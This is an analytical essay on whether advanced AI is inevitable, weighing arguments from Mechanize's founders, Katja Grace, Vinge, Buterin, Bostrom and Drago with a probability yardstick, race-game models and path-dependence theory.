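# Is Advanced AI Inevitable? Technological Irreversibility and Technological Optimism

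## What the two stances claim

Technological inevitability is the idea that some inventions will arrive whatever people decide about them. On the inevitability view of AI, one of these inventions is advanced AI, a loose term for systems that could do most or all human intellectual work, or do it far better than any human. On the shaping view, human choices can change whether, when or in what form such systems arrive. The dispute is older than AI. Scholars have argued since at least the time of Karl Marx over how far machines determine the society around them, and much of the vocabulary of the AI debate comes from that argument.

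Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, state the inevitability view bluntly in *The future of AI is already written*. They argue that the choice between building AI agents that take over entire jobs and building AI tools that help people do those jobs is a false one, because agents will be so much more useful that someone is bound to build them. They write that "the only real choice is whether to hasten this technological revolution ourselves" or leave it to others. Katja Grace (2022), of the research group AI Impacts, had already rejected the idea that technology is a path the world must follow. She wrote *Let’s think about slowing down AI* for people who feared that AI could kill everyone but dismissed the idea of slowing it down. Many of them held this view of technology, and Grace answered that the world "barely pursues any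 technologies".

The two statements conflict less than they seem to. Grace's count includes machines that nobody wants, and her first example is a device that sprays excrement in its user's eyes. She puts an AI that would ruin its own makers in the same category, since nobody has an economic incentive to build it. Barnett and his co-founders have in mind an AI that makes its owners rich. Both sides could be right if builders can tell the two kinds of AI apart, though Grace allows that they might fail to, through error or because they are "very committed to being wrong". The main conflict is over her further claim that people have also held back very valuable technologies out of concern for safety or ethics, which depends on the historical cases.

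### Four claims inside one word

The word "inevitable" runs together at least four claims about a technology:

- Eventual arrival: if research continues, somebody will build it at some time.
- Early arrival: somebody will build it soon after it becomes possible, whatever anyone does to prevent it.
- Fixed form: it will take roughly the same form and use, whoever builds it.
- Irreversibility: once it exists, people cannot give it up or lose it again.

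One of these four claims can be true without the others, as the household refrigerator illustrates. Suppose ice merchants had kept cooling machines out of kitchens for sixty years, the machines then came in several rival designs, and people later tired of them and went back to cellars and daily shopping. Eventual arrival would be true of that refrigerator, and the other three claims would be false. Irreversibility alone would be true if nobody had to invent the refrigerator and its designers could have chosen among several forms, but there was no going back once supermarkets and large cities had grown up around cold storage. Fixed form alone would be true if physics allowed only one practical kitchen machine, but legislatures remained free to permit, postpone or scrap it.

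Early arrival is hard to separate from eventual arrival, because whatever arrives early has arrived. They differ only because early arrival is conditional on the technology being possible. If small cooling machines had turned out to be unworkable, "Someone will build one as soon as it is possible" might still have been a fair account of how eager people were, even though no one would have built a refrigerator. This matters for AI because some of the most confident predictions depend on the same condition.

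The history of real refrigerators bears on one of the four. *Prophets of Inevitability* (MIT Technology Review, 1998) attributes the electric motor in kitchen refrigerators to the electric power industry, which had influenced consumers' choices decades earlier. The alternative was a refrigerator that burned natural gas. The column covers this in one sentence and cites no evidence, so it is a weak historical source. Even if the account is true, it counts only against fixed form, because kitchens would have had refrigerators either way. It is easy to confuse a technology's form with its arrival when discussing AI, too. Someone may show that a technology could have looked different and conclude that it need not have come, or show that it was bound to come and conclude that nobody could have altered it.

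The irreversibility of a technology is also different from the irreversibility of its effects. A society could in principle lose the knowledge of how to build a weapon and still live with what the weapon did. Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the blockchain platform Ethereum, worries about "irreversible human disempowerment" in Buterin (2025), *d/acc*, which would be an effect of a technology.

### A yardstick for arrival

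Arguments about inevitability usually lack a unit. The yardstick that follows is this report's own: a technology is inevitable by date T to the extent that the chance of somebody's building it by T stays the same under the strongest feasible effort to prevent it. Write P₀(T) for the chance on the course the world would otherwise take, and P₁(T) for the chance under that effort. Then

$$I(T) = \frac{P_1(T)}{P_0(T)}$$

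A value near 1 means the effort barely changes the chance by date T, while a value near 0 means it removes nearly all of it. Delay is the shift in the median date, that is, the date at which P₁ reaches one half minus the date at which P₀ does.

The date matters, as an invented example shows. Suppose that if nobody resists a technology, it has an 80 percent chance of existing by 2040 and a 95 percent chance by 2100, with a median date of 2033. Under the strongest feasible resistance, the chances fall to 20 percent and 90 percent, and the median moves to 2060. Then I is 0.25 for 2040 and about 0.95 for 2100, and the delay is 27 years. Someone who calls the technology inevitable with 2100 in mind and someone who says people can stop it with 2040 in mind can both be right.

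The ratio misleads when P₀ is small. A technology with a 2 percent chance of arriving, resisted or not, has a ratio of 1, but nobody would call it inevitable, so I(T) should always be reported with P₀(T). If P₁ never reaches one half, there is no second median and the delay has no upper limit, which makes prevention the extreme case of delay.

Most of the disagreement is about what counts as "feasible". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, asks readers of *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) to suppose that every government understood the threat of superhuman intelligence and was in "deadly fear" of it. He thinks progress towards it would continue anyway, because the economic and military advantage of each step is so compelling that a ban merely ensures that someone else takes that step first. In the yardstick's terms, I stays near 1 even under the greatest effort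 anyone could imagine. Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, expects someone to create a superintelligent AI eventually "unless" there is a world government strong enough to detect and stop every small group working on its own graphics chips. Arrival is therefore avoidable if such a government is feasible, and close to certain if it isn't. Vinge and Buterin may disagree less about AI here than about how much a frightened world could do, which is a question of political science.

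By the same measure, Barnett and colleagues concede more than their title suggests. They write that barriers and bans "will only delay the inevitable", but they put no limit on the delay, which could be six months or eighty years. Examples of inventions that came quickly when nobody stood in the way do not help to set a limit, because they are evidence about P₀ and not P₁. Grace had already described this way of thinking, in what she calls a weak guess that may be unfair. She suspects that people who think about AI risk treat any force above zero as arbitrarily strong, and so count a stall that cannot last for ever as no stall at all.

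How much a delay is worth depends on what people do with it. If liability rules proved too weak, Buterin would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment. He argues in *d/acc* that a year of work in "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacent work. He gives no basis for that figure, which reads as rhetoric. But the structure of the argument is sound, and someone who accepts it can believe that advanced AI will eventually arrive and still think that people's choices matter.

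The yardstick measures only whether the technology arrives. To test whether its form is fixed, one has to assume that it arrives and compare what different builders would make. To test irreversibility, one similarly assumes that the technology already exists and estimates how likely people are to still have it at date T if they try as hard as they feasibly can to get rid of it.

### Determinism and social construction

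Technological determinism is a family of theories in which technology develops by its own logic and drives social change. Someone can accept either of these claims without the other. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, collected thirteen essays on the second claim, about how far, and by what means, a society's technology determines its political, social, economic and cultural forms. In the most famous statement of that claim, Marx wrote that the hand-mill "gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill society with the industrial capitalist. This doesn't imply that anyone had to build a steam-mill. A later article by Robert Heilbroner reopened the question among historians of technology. The inevitability view of AI needs the first claim, that technology develops by its own logic. Barnett and colleagues state outright that humanity will develop roughly the same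 technologies in roughly the same order, because of the tech tree (the order in which inventions depend on earlier ones) and economic incentives. Scholars mostly use "determinist" as a reproach, which is unfortunate because the claims under the label vary a lot in strength and some of them are plausible.

The main opposing view is the social construction of technology, a school of sociologists and historians who hold that social groups settle what a technology becomes. Engineers, firms, regulators and users want different things from a new device and bargain and fight over it, so which design survives depends on who wins as well as on how well it works. The columnist in MIT Technology Review argued for a strong version of this position, writing that whoever looks closely at an emerging technology finds social, cultural and political choices where the prophets see forces and laws, and that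 "nothing is historically necessary". The columnist reported in 1998 that historians and sociologists who study technology had come to find talk of inevitability laughable.

That goes too far, because a historian can find a choice at every step of a design's development without learning whether different choices would have led to a different outcome. EBSCO's reference article *Technological determinism* describes a milder objection. Opponents of determinism grant that society may reorganise itself around a technology, but they hold that society's desires and demands drive the technology's development. For example, companies develop drugs because people are already ill and want treatment. This is true, but by itself it gives the shaping view little support. If nearly everyone everywhere wants the same treatment, demand will produce the drug about as reliably as any inner logic of technology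 could. The shaping view also requires that wants differ enough between societies, or that people can overrule their wants often enough, to change what people build.

Matthijs Maas looks for evidence of that kind in premodern societies. In *No True Scotland*, he collects cases where their technology diverged in surprising ways, and thinks these should persuade readers that the viable branches of the tech tree are "broader and more numerous" than one would naively assume, if not unlimited. He also questions whether such cases reveal much about modern technology. If they do, they weaken fixed form, but they would weaken eventual arrival only where a society able to build a technology went without it for good.

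Both schools may also be describing the same process at different scales. A scholar who follows one design from meeting to meeting will see decisions, while one who compares continents over thousands of years will see the same few inventions recur. It isn't obvious which scale is right for AI, though looking at three or four frontier companies over a decade is closer to the first.

### Two meanings of technological optimism

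In the ordinary sense, a technological optimist believes that technology will do more good than harm. In 2022, the philosopher John Danaher proposed a stricter definition, on which technology plays a key part in making good prevail over bad in the world. This seems too strict for most purposes, because someone who expects technology to improve life enormously but has no opinion on the overall balance of good and evil would not count as an optimist. For decisions about AI, it is enough to ask whether one should prefer the technology's arrival to going without it.

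The answer to that question depends on the odds of a bad outcome as well as on which outcome is most likely. Buterin cites a 2022 survey in which machine-learning researchers, on average, put the chance that AI will kill everyone at 5 to 10 percent. Someone could accept that figure, think a good outcome is by far the most likely, and still not welcome the technology. Buterin calls himself a techno-optimist about technology as a whole, but he describes AI as a different kind of thing, a new type of mind that needs unique care.

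Some writers instead use "optimism" to mean confidence that people can steer technology. Danaher's view is close to this. He thinks strong forms of techno-optimism are hard to justify and defends a modest form that rests on human agency. Someone can be optimistic in one sense but not the other. The founders of Mechanize are optimistic about where technology is going, but they think its course is already fixed and so deny that anyone has much control over it. Grace holds nearly the opposite view, with some confidence in people's ability to choose and considerable worry about the technology. Below, "optimism" has its ordinary meaning unless the text explicitly mentions steering.

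### Who holds what

Expecting advanced AI and welcoming it are separate matters. Fisher and Severini (2025) note in *Making AI Inevitable* that the question of whether AI will transform society comes before the question of whether the transformation will help or harm. Combining the two questions gives four positions, each of which someone holds. None of these holders fits a short label exactly, and the table records where they differ from it.

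| | Will someone build it? | Can people change when? | Can people change its form? | Is it welcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and colleagues | Yes | Yes, they can hasten or delay it | No, to a first approximation | Yes |
| Vinge | Yes, if it is possible at all | Hardly | Somewhat, through the starting conditions | Mostly feared, though he ends undecided |
| Buterin | Yes, short of a very powerful world government | Yes, for a time | Yes | Technology in general, yes; superintelligence only in the right form |
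| Grace | Open | Yes | Yes | No, on the premise she argues from |

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil hold that full automation is inevitable and good. They expect material abundance, medical cures that could greatly extend billions of lives, and eventually the end of chronic pain, and they conclude that "we should be glad". They address this part of the essay to a reader who accepts that automation is coming but would still like to delay it. This assumes that delay is possible, so they need the argument that automation is good because the argument that it is inevitable does not rule out delay. They also have a commercial stake in being believed, and their last paragraph recruits software engineers who want to "help accelerate the inevitable".

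Vinge's essay is the classic statement of the view that advanced AI is both inevitable and dangerous. He calls the point when greater-than-human intelligence begins to drive progress the Singularity, because he thinks existing models of the future would fail there, and he says he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He writes that the consequences could be "pretty bad", and that human extinction is one possibility and may not be the most frightening. But his claim of inevitability is conditional: "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He takes seriously the chance that it cannot, for instance because single neurons compute far more than most researchers supposed. He is therefore confident that the Singularity would come early if it came, but less confident that it will come at all.

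He also thinks people have some influence over the form advanced AI takes. He compares them to people starting an avalanche, who can set its initial conditions but may not know which nudge is right. He had hoped to show that amplifying human intelligence was clearly safer than building separate machines, but he admits he could not. He is more pessimistic about safeguards. He argues that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would make it less able than an unrestricted one, and that human competition would then favour the dangerous version. By the end he doubts that the new era fits the categories of good and evil at all, so the label "dangerous" describes most of the essay well but not its last page.

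Buterin is usually the example of someone who finds technology steerable and good. His programme, defensive acceleration or d/acc, is to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves and that spread power, ahead of those that help attackers or concentrate control. He argues that solar panels improved because decades of concern about climate change led engineers to work on them and companies and governments to fund them, not because they were a "preordained" part of the energy tech tree. This evidence is suggestive at best, since solar power might have become cheap later without that concern. On AI, his disagreement with Mechanize is mainly about form. Both distinguish AI as a tool in human hands from AI as an autonomous agent. Barnett and his colleagues think the agent must prevail, because a tool is slowed by its reliance on a human user. Buterin wants tools now and, later, brain-computer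 interfaces that couple people and machines increasingly closely.

He raises the best objection to this himself when he concedes that, under any degree of competition, civilisations in which humans take a back seat would outperform those that insist on human control. This is very nearly the Mechanize argument. His answer is to merge with the machines, since a person who thinks at something like machine speed would no longer hold the system back. He presents this as the most natural option for a future that is both superintelligent and human. His whole position depends on whether such a merger can keep pace with AI that has no human in it, and he gives no estimate of whether it can. He is lukewarm about slowing down in general. He accepts that such strategies can work in some contexts, and he credits nuclear non-proliferation with success so far, but "they cannot work forever".

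Grace, in the remaining corner, is more cautious than her place there implies. She assumes the danger rather than arguing for it, because she is addressing readers who already fear that someone will build a machine that annihilates humanity. She says she has no strong view on whether to slow AI research, though she thinks the naive first guess should be "a strong 'probably'" and the option deserves real thought before anyone dismisses it. She does take a position on choice, guessing that people make "real choices about technology" and that the economic forces against them are weaker than commonly thought. Her definition of slowing AI could even include permanently ending some kinds of system if they proved inherently unsafe. This directly contradicts Barnett and his colleagues, who think humanity cannot give up a technology of great economic or military value.

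The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* takes a further position, which has no square of its own. It predicts that large economic and social effects will take decades, because AI methods, the applications that firms build from them, and the adoption of those applications each move at a different pace. It argues that superintelligent AI, as people usually conceive it, is an incoherent idea. It also predicts that control will stay mainly with people and organisations, and that people's work will increasingly consist of supervising AI. Nobody who holds this view can assign a value to I(T) for superintelligence, since there is no agreed thing to build. On this view, new methods could still keep arriving more or less whatever anyone does, but most of what people care about would then depend on adoption, which hospitals, courts and employers decide one at a time.

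## Theories of why technologies arrive and how far choices can change them

Barnett and colleagues give an argument for their view as well as a slogan. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People discover the tech tree and do not design it, so nobody chooses the order in which inventions become possible.
2. People cannot forgo a technology that offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages and has no good substitute.
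3. AI that fully replaces human workers is such a technology.
4. Full automation is therefore inevitable.

The conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3 even if premise 1 is false. Premise 1 mostly affects timing, since it is their reason for expecting an invention to arrive soon after its prerequisites. Besides allowing for delay, they concede that human cloning "appears to be a genuine counterexample". They are also careless about certainty, writing in a single sentence that AI which replaces workers will "likely" be far more competitive than AI which assists them, and that this makes the creation of AI which replaces workers inevitable. Someone who gives premises 2 and 3 an 80 percent chance each, and treats them as independent, should give a 64 percent chance that both are true.

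### The tech tree

Some of premise 1 is beyond dispute. Nobody could have built a telescope before someone learned to grind lenses. But such a dependency sets only the earliest possible date for an invention, not whether anyone will make it then. As evidence that someone will, Barnett and colleagues cite inventions that several people made independently and isolated societies that developed alike. By their account, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been apart for more than 10,000 years when Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519, yet both had irrigated farming, cities on a grid, money, tax officials and standing armies. They conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

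In *Technocalvinism*, Drago replies to the essay section by section. He co-founded Workshop Labs, a company that wants to build AI models tied to individual users, so he too is making an argument that favours his company's product. His title refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born whom to save and whom to damn. Drago thinks believing that technology is predestined similarly frees its builders from blame.

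Drago's main example against premise 1 is the wheel, which Barnett and colleagues list among the things that distant civilisations invented separately. Mesoamericans put wheels on children's toys but built no carts, although the Maya laid paved causeways, one of them more than sixty miles long. Some historians attribute this to a lack of draught animals, but Drago doubts that explanation because people can push a wheelbarrow. Mesoamericans did discover the wheel, as premise 1 would lead one to expect, but they went without its most valuable use for centuries. This counts against fixed form, which covers a technology's use as well as its design, but not against eventual arrival.

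Carts did eventually reach Mexico. Drago answers that the claim of inevitability becomes unfalsifiable if its defenders can always ask for more time, and that diffusion is not the same as invention. His logic is right, but defenders can make the claim testable by attaching a date. Barnett and colleagues do this for GPT-4. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model at its level existed only from about 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 and released it in 2023. Two years is quick, but this is only one case, and the computing power existed partly because people had already chosen to spend money on large neural networks.

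Drago lists some of the choices behind the AI boom. Google published the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, when secrecy would have been more profitable. Donors who expected no return funded OpenAI as a non-profit. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, although most people there did not believe it would succeed. He concludes that these choices brought general intelligence decades closer. The examples make it plausible that the choices changed the arrival date, but they don't support a shift of decades, since a rival could have taken any of these steps a little later.

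### Technologies that nobody can refuse

Drago objects that Barnett and colleagues first say technologies emerge almost spontaneously once the conditions are in place, but later say this only of technologies with a decisive advantage. They argue that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, oil, gas and dams could do the same work at a similar price, whereas nuclear weapons had no equal and many states built them. Drago finds this circular because it counts a technology as decisive if people developed it early and as not decisive if they left it alone. The argument does risk being circular, but a historian could avoid this by rating how large and how quick an advantage people expected from each technology before looking at what became of it.

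Barnett and colleagues say people have held back from human cloning because it would take many decades, if not centuries, to pay off. But a state that cloned its most gifted scientists might see results in thirty years, and Barnett and colleagues already know that people held back when they judge whether that is too slow to tempt anyone. They also say that one generation of restraint tells us little about more tempting technologies. That may be true, but many people who want to slow AI down are asking for a delay of about one generation. The example is consistent with the claim that technologies eventually arrive, but it weakens the claim that they arrive early, at least when their rewards come slowly.

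Drago's best point against premise 2 draws on the condition about substitutes. If a technology is irresistible only because it has no substitute, people can make it resistible by creating one. He cites renewable energy, which governments and investors supported until it could compete with fossil fuels. Buterin similarly cited solar panels. The argument works only when the substitute ends up nearly as good, and whether that can happen for AI is the matter in dispute.

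His example of the space race is less convincing. The United States developed technology that ordinary markets would not have paid for until much later, but Barnett and colleagues already accept that people can hasten a technology. One determined government can do that, whereas a technology is forgone only if everyone able to build it chooses not to.

### Agents against tools

Premise 3 combines the claims that AI brings overwhelming advantages and that only AI which replaces workers brings them in full. Barnett and colleagues defend the second claim with the example of cleaning a room. A worker with a vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm still has to be in the room, but a thousand fully autonomous robots can clean a thousand rooms with no workers. They think the same holds for virtually every job.

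Drago replies that tools that help workers might improve faster than systems that replace them. Products often get cheaper and better as more people buy them, and individuals who want to keep their place in the economy outnumber firms that want to automate. Individuals also buy and give feedback sooner than large firms do. He wants developers to build models that act for one person and draw on that person's private knowledge, cheap models that small groups can run themselves, and systems with superhuman skill in a single field, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He admits in a note that the number of customers is not the same as their purchasing power, and says he cannot guarantee success.

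This argument concerns the next several years. It relies partly on how poorly autonomous agents performed in 2025, which is a bad guide to the long run, and it does not address the bottleneck problem in the room-cleaning example. A tool that needs a person will cost at least as much as that person's time. Drago's reply is strongest where the person adds something the machine lacks, such as knowledge of a particular customer or legal responsibility for a decision. Barnett and colleagues do not discuss how much of the economy involves such work, so their claim about virtually every job rests on an analogy.

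His other lever is talent, because few people can advance the frontier of AI. He reports that one researcher turned down a billion dollars from Meta until the company reportedly added another half a billion. If money cannot buy progress without these people, their refusals matter. He is unfair to mock Mechanize for recruiting on the grounds that nobody needs to work for something inevitable, since a company can believe that a technology will arrive anyway and still want it sooner, or want the profits. Still, losing any engineer who speeds up the work would slow it down.

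### The technological completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) gives the most careful statement of the view that technologies eventually arrive. His technological completion conjecture is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". By "possible" he means consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

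Bostrom's conjecture is about capabilities rather than the particular technologies that provide them. For example, autonomous AI might provide the capability to do intellectual work far beyond what any person can do today, but so might the enhanced or machine-linked humans that Vinge and Buterin discuss. Either would satisfy the conjecture. Bostrom adds that people may obtain a capability and never use it, and he allows that history may contain forks that lead to quite different technological systems. Someone can therefore accept the conjecture in full and still reject Mechanize's claim that autonomous agents must win.

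If nobody funds a line of research, Bostrom expects that people will eventually either reach the same capability by an indirect route or make enough general progress that even a tiny effort on the neglected route succeeds. Either could take ten years or a thousand, so the conjecture gives no date. Charles Babbage designed a mechanical calculating engine in the 1820s, and engineers completed most of it only in 1991. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, cites this as a case of the conjecture coming true, and notes that the tolerances achievable in Babbage's day would probably have sufficed. The engine supports the claim that technologies arrive eventually, but not that they arrive early, since it took more than a century and a half to build.

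A simple calculation shows what the conjecture assumes about restraint. The numbers are invented. If somebody has a 1 percent chance of building a forbidden technology each year, and the chance never changes, then it is more likely than not to exist after 69 years. At 0.1 percent, that takes 693 years. In both cases arrival is certain in the long run. But suppose the chance starts at 1 percent and shrinks by a twentieth of itself every year, because enforcement improves or interest fades. Then the total chance that anyone ever builds it is only about 18 percent. Writing $h_t$ for the chance in year $t$, the probability of permanent avoidance is

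$$\prod_{t=1}^{\infty}(1-h_t)$$

and this stays above zero when every $h_t$ is below 1 and the yearly chances add up to a finite sum. Bostrom's reasoning implies that they do not, since he expects neglected technologies to become easier with time. Someone who believes in lasting restraint has to think that control improves faster than the technology gets easier.

Bostrom doesn't claim to have settled this, and he names two ways the conjecture could be false. Some possible capability might be so hard to achieve that no amount of effort reaches it, or people might never develop something they could have developed, even though research in general continues. Permanent restraint would be an example of the second. The conjecture therefore assumes that selective restraint won't succeed, and is not independent evidence that it must fail.

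Sandberg disproves the strict claim that every possible machine will be built. The number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, while time and matter are finite, so there must be fairly simple machines that nobody will ever build. He finds this uninteresting, and thinks what matters is whether an advanced civilisation can achieve every significant capability, or could achieve a missing one if somebody needed or wanted it. This version is considerably weaker than Bostrom's, because a civilisation that could build a superhuman AI but never does would satisfy it but not Bostrom's.

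Bostrom's conjecture applies only if research continues, which limits what could refute it. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm, and people often cite him to show that individuals can change history. But if the warning had led to a nuclear war that ended organised research, the conjecture would not have been refuted, because its condition would not have been met. The same would be true if people deliberately ended all research, which almost nobody proposes. A broad and lasting halt to one field is a harder case, because it isn't clear whether development efforts would have "effectively ceased" in the relevant sense.

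### Competition as a filter

Bostrom's conjecture does not explain why societies with different values would take up the same technologies. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed an explanation he calls military–economic adaptationism. Societies differ in the machines they use and in how they organise themselves around them. Those that become richer or stronger conquer their rivals, outgrow them, or frighten them into copying. Societies that reject a useful technology lose ground until they disappear or change their minds. The pressure to adopt comes from other societies, so the theory does not need to assume that technology has a drive of its own.

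The mechanism also gives a reason for Dafoe's claim that determinism should fit large scales and long periods, while social construction fits small scales and short periods. A firm or a town can choose an inferior design and survive for years, because the penalty builds up slowly. If one society grows by 2 percent a year and another by 1 percent, the faster one gains about 10 percent on the other in a decade, and a stubborn government can ignore a gap of that size. After two centuries the gap is about sevenfold.

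How long a period counts as long depends on the size of the advantage. Barnett and colleagues expect any nation that rejects AI to fall far behind quickly. If AI raised a country's growth from 2 to 12 percent a year, its output relative to a rival that abstained and kept growing at 2 percent would be about two and a half times as high after ten years. These figures are illustrative, but they show that the AI dispute is not necessarily small in scale just because it has lasted only a few years.

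Competition is stronger in some places than in others. Drago notes, as evidence against determinism, that many societies in Africa, Asia and the Americas never formed states because they lacked the kind of rivalry that produced states elsewhere. This is a better argument against the Mechanize version of determinism than against Dafoe's, which predicts it. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Mechanize by a self-described technological determinist, offers the Amish as a group that still lives without much modern technology despite every incentive to adopt it, and suggests that in feudal times stronger neighbours would have conquered a society like theirs. Today the Amish are presumably protected by the law of the much more powerful country around them. So a group can refuse a technology when someone else holds back the competitors who would otherwise take advantage of the refusal.

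States have no such protector. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom describes the present world order as a "semi-anarchic default condition", in which governments cannot watch their populations closely enough to prevent every forbidden act, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and people's motives vary so widely that some will do nearly anything. He imagines that when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he had discovered a way to make an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Szilard would have had to persuade his colleagues to stay silent, but few would obey without a reason, and explaining the danger would spread the knowledge. Bostrom concludes that the secret would get out, probably soon.

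Bostrom imagines a nuclear weapon that a student could make in an afternoon. Real nuclear weapons need several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce, which he attributes to luck. The number of possible builders matters because all of them have to abstain. If each has a 99 percent chance of abstaining, independently of the rest, there is a 98 percent chance that two builders will both abstain, but only a 37 percent chance that a hundred all will.

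Dafoe's mechanism explains how a technology spreads better than why it first appears, because a state cannot lose a war to a machine that nobody has built. Before a technology exists, the only selection pressure comes from states' fear that a rival will build it, which depends on what they believe about each other.

### Racing and abstaining

A small invented example shows how those beliefs matter. Two states can each race to build advanced AI or abstain. A state that succeeds alone gains W. If both abstain, each gets B, the value of carrying on as they are. Building the AI brings a catastrophe with probability q, which costs each state L whoever caused it. When the other state abstains, racing is worth

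$$(1-q)W-qL$$

and mutual abstention is stable when this is no greater than B, which means

$$q \ge \frac{W-B}{W+L}$$

With W = 10, B = 6 and L = 30, the threshold is 4/40, or 10 percent. Above a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, neither state gains by breaking a mutual halt, so no treaty has to force them to keep it. This result conflicts with the common assumption that rivals always have a reason to defect. It resembles Grace's point that nobody has an incentive to build something that would ruin them.

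But a halt may not be the only stable outcome. Suppose that when both states race, each has an even chance of winning, the loser gets nothing, and the risk of catastrophe is the same as when only one races. If that risk is 20 percent, each state's payoffs are as follows.

| | The other state abstains | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| It abstains | 6 | −6 |
| It races | 2 | −2 |

A state does best to abstain if it expects its rival to abstain. If it expects its rival to race, it does best to race too, because it will suffer any catastrophe either way and racing gives it a chance at the prize. Both states would much prefer the halt, but they can end up in a race that neither has a reason to leave on its own. Whether they do depends on how much they trust each other. With these numbers, a state should abstain if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to abstain. If the risk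 of catastrophe is 30 percent, about 30 percent confidence is enough, but at the 10 percent threshold the state must be certain. Inspections and other forms of assurance can therefore change the outcome without changing what either state wants.

Much of this depends on two assumptions. The first is that the states agree about the risk. If one of them puts it at 5 percent, that state values racing alone at 8 and will break the halt, however frightened the other is. The second is that a second racer adds no danger. If competition made both states hasty and raised the risk from 20 percent to above roughly 31 percent, staying out would become the better choice even against a rival that races, and abstention would be the only stable outcome. Vinge expected governments in "deadly fear" to continue anyway. In this example, they continue if they fear each other's success more than the machine, or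 if they cannot tell whether the other side has stopped.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a well-known model of an AI race in 2013 in which teams cannot abstain. Each team chooses only its safety level, from 0 to 1, and its speed is its skill minus that level. The fastest team wins, and its AI avoids disaster with a probability equal to the safety level the team chose. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

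When two teams know each other's skill, the level of safety the leader can choose without being overtaken depends on its advantage in skill, d, and the enmity between the teams, e. If the leader chooses safety s, the weaker team can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s − d. The weaker team values that win at about s − d and a win by the leader at (1 − e)s, so it does better by overtaking whenever s is greater than d/e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most d/e. With an advantage of 0.2 and complete enmity (e = 1), this means safety of 0.2 and an 80 percent chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.4, the chance of disaster falls to 50 percent, and at 0.2 or below the leader can be fully safe.

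The three researchers found that more teams and more enmity between them can make disaster more likely, especially when cutting corners matters more than skill. They also found that danger rises as teams learn more about each other's abilities. A team that learns how close its rival is has a reason to cut corners. In the two-state example, information helps because a state that learns its rival has stopped can stop too. Inspectors who check a halt would probably learn both whether a rival has stopped and how close it is.

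The model by Armstrong and his colleagues assumes that somebody builds the AI, so it cannot be evidence that somebody always will. It concerns how safe the winner's AI is. Read that way, it supports the shaping view, because safety in the model depends partly on the number of teams and the hostility between them, which governments and companies can affect.

### Path dependence

Path dependence concerns which version of a technology people end up with, whereas the theories so far have mostly concerned whether they build it at all. The simplest model of path dependence is an urn that the mathematician George Pólya studied. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. At each step, a ball is drawn at random and put back with another of the same colour. After any number of draws, every possible count of red balls is equally likely. For example, after two draws the urn holds four balls,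 and it is equally likely that one, two or three of them are red. As the urn fills, the share of red balls settles towards a fixed value, which can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

The final share of red depends mostly on the early draws. The first draw moves the share from a half to either a third or two thirds, while the thousandth moves it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If technologies compete like this, a small push at the start changes the outcome more than a large one later, and someone who sees only the final share could easily conclude that a chance outcome was bound to happen.

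The economist W. Brian Arthur gave the idea an economic form in 1989. Two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive in random order. Half of the buyers prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology also becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, because users share knowledge or producers learn. In an invented example, a buyer gets a value of 10 from their favourite and 8 from the other, plus 0.1 for every earlier adopter of the one they choose. Once A leads by more than 20 adopters, even buyers who prefer B choose A, so its lead keeps growing and the market is locked in. Chance decides which technology reaches that lead first. Without the value added by earlier adopters, every buyer would choose their favourite and the market would split about evenly, whatever order they arrived in.

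The worse technology can win. Even if B would have improved three times as fast with use, A could capture the market after a lucky start, and no single buyer would then gain by switching to B. Drago's hopes for AI that assists workers rest on similar reasoning. He thinks the incentive to build it is strongest while ordinary people still have money to spend, and that it could later become too expensive compared with automation, even if it would have been viable earlier.

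Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, also economists, object that harmful lock-in is much rarer than such models suggest. They accept that early events can have lasting effects, but many of these are harmless, and others look like mistakes only in hindsight. The more troubling outcomes are those that people could have recognised as bad and avoided at the time, but Liebowitz and Margolis argue that somebody then stands to profit from correcting them. The owner of a better technology can subsidise early buyers, lease the equipment, or guarantee that it will work with other products. They also re-examined the most famous supposed example, the QWERTY keyboard, and found that the evidence for the rival Dvorak layout being better was weak and depended partly on tests in which that layout's inventor had an interest.

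This objection is strong when the people who suffer from the worse technology would also pay for a better one, but weaker when the harm falls on outsiders. If one form of AI is slightly more profitable for its users but more dangerous for everyone else, nobody can earn the full value of moving the world to the safer form. Markets may then lock in a bad outcome without any entrepreneur missing a chance to profit.

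Neither the urn model nor Arthur's model can show that a technology is avoidable, because every draw adds a ball and every buyer adopts something. Both models weaken the claim that a technology's form is fixed, but not the claim that it will arrive. Sandberg describes the completion conjecture as, in a sense, a denial of path dependence, but only over the whole of history, and he notes that most studies of path dependence cover much shorter periods. The conjecture is therefore compatible with path dependence, since a technology could lose out for eighty years through bad luck and still arrive eventually.

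Those eighty years would matter to the people who lived through them. *Water Above the Ocean* makes this point with the end of British rule, which it treats as inevitable in every large colony. The United States broke away early, Canada and Australia gained their powers gradually, and India became independent amid the displacement of millions and hundreds of thousands of deaths. The way each country became independent still affects its people.

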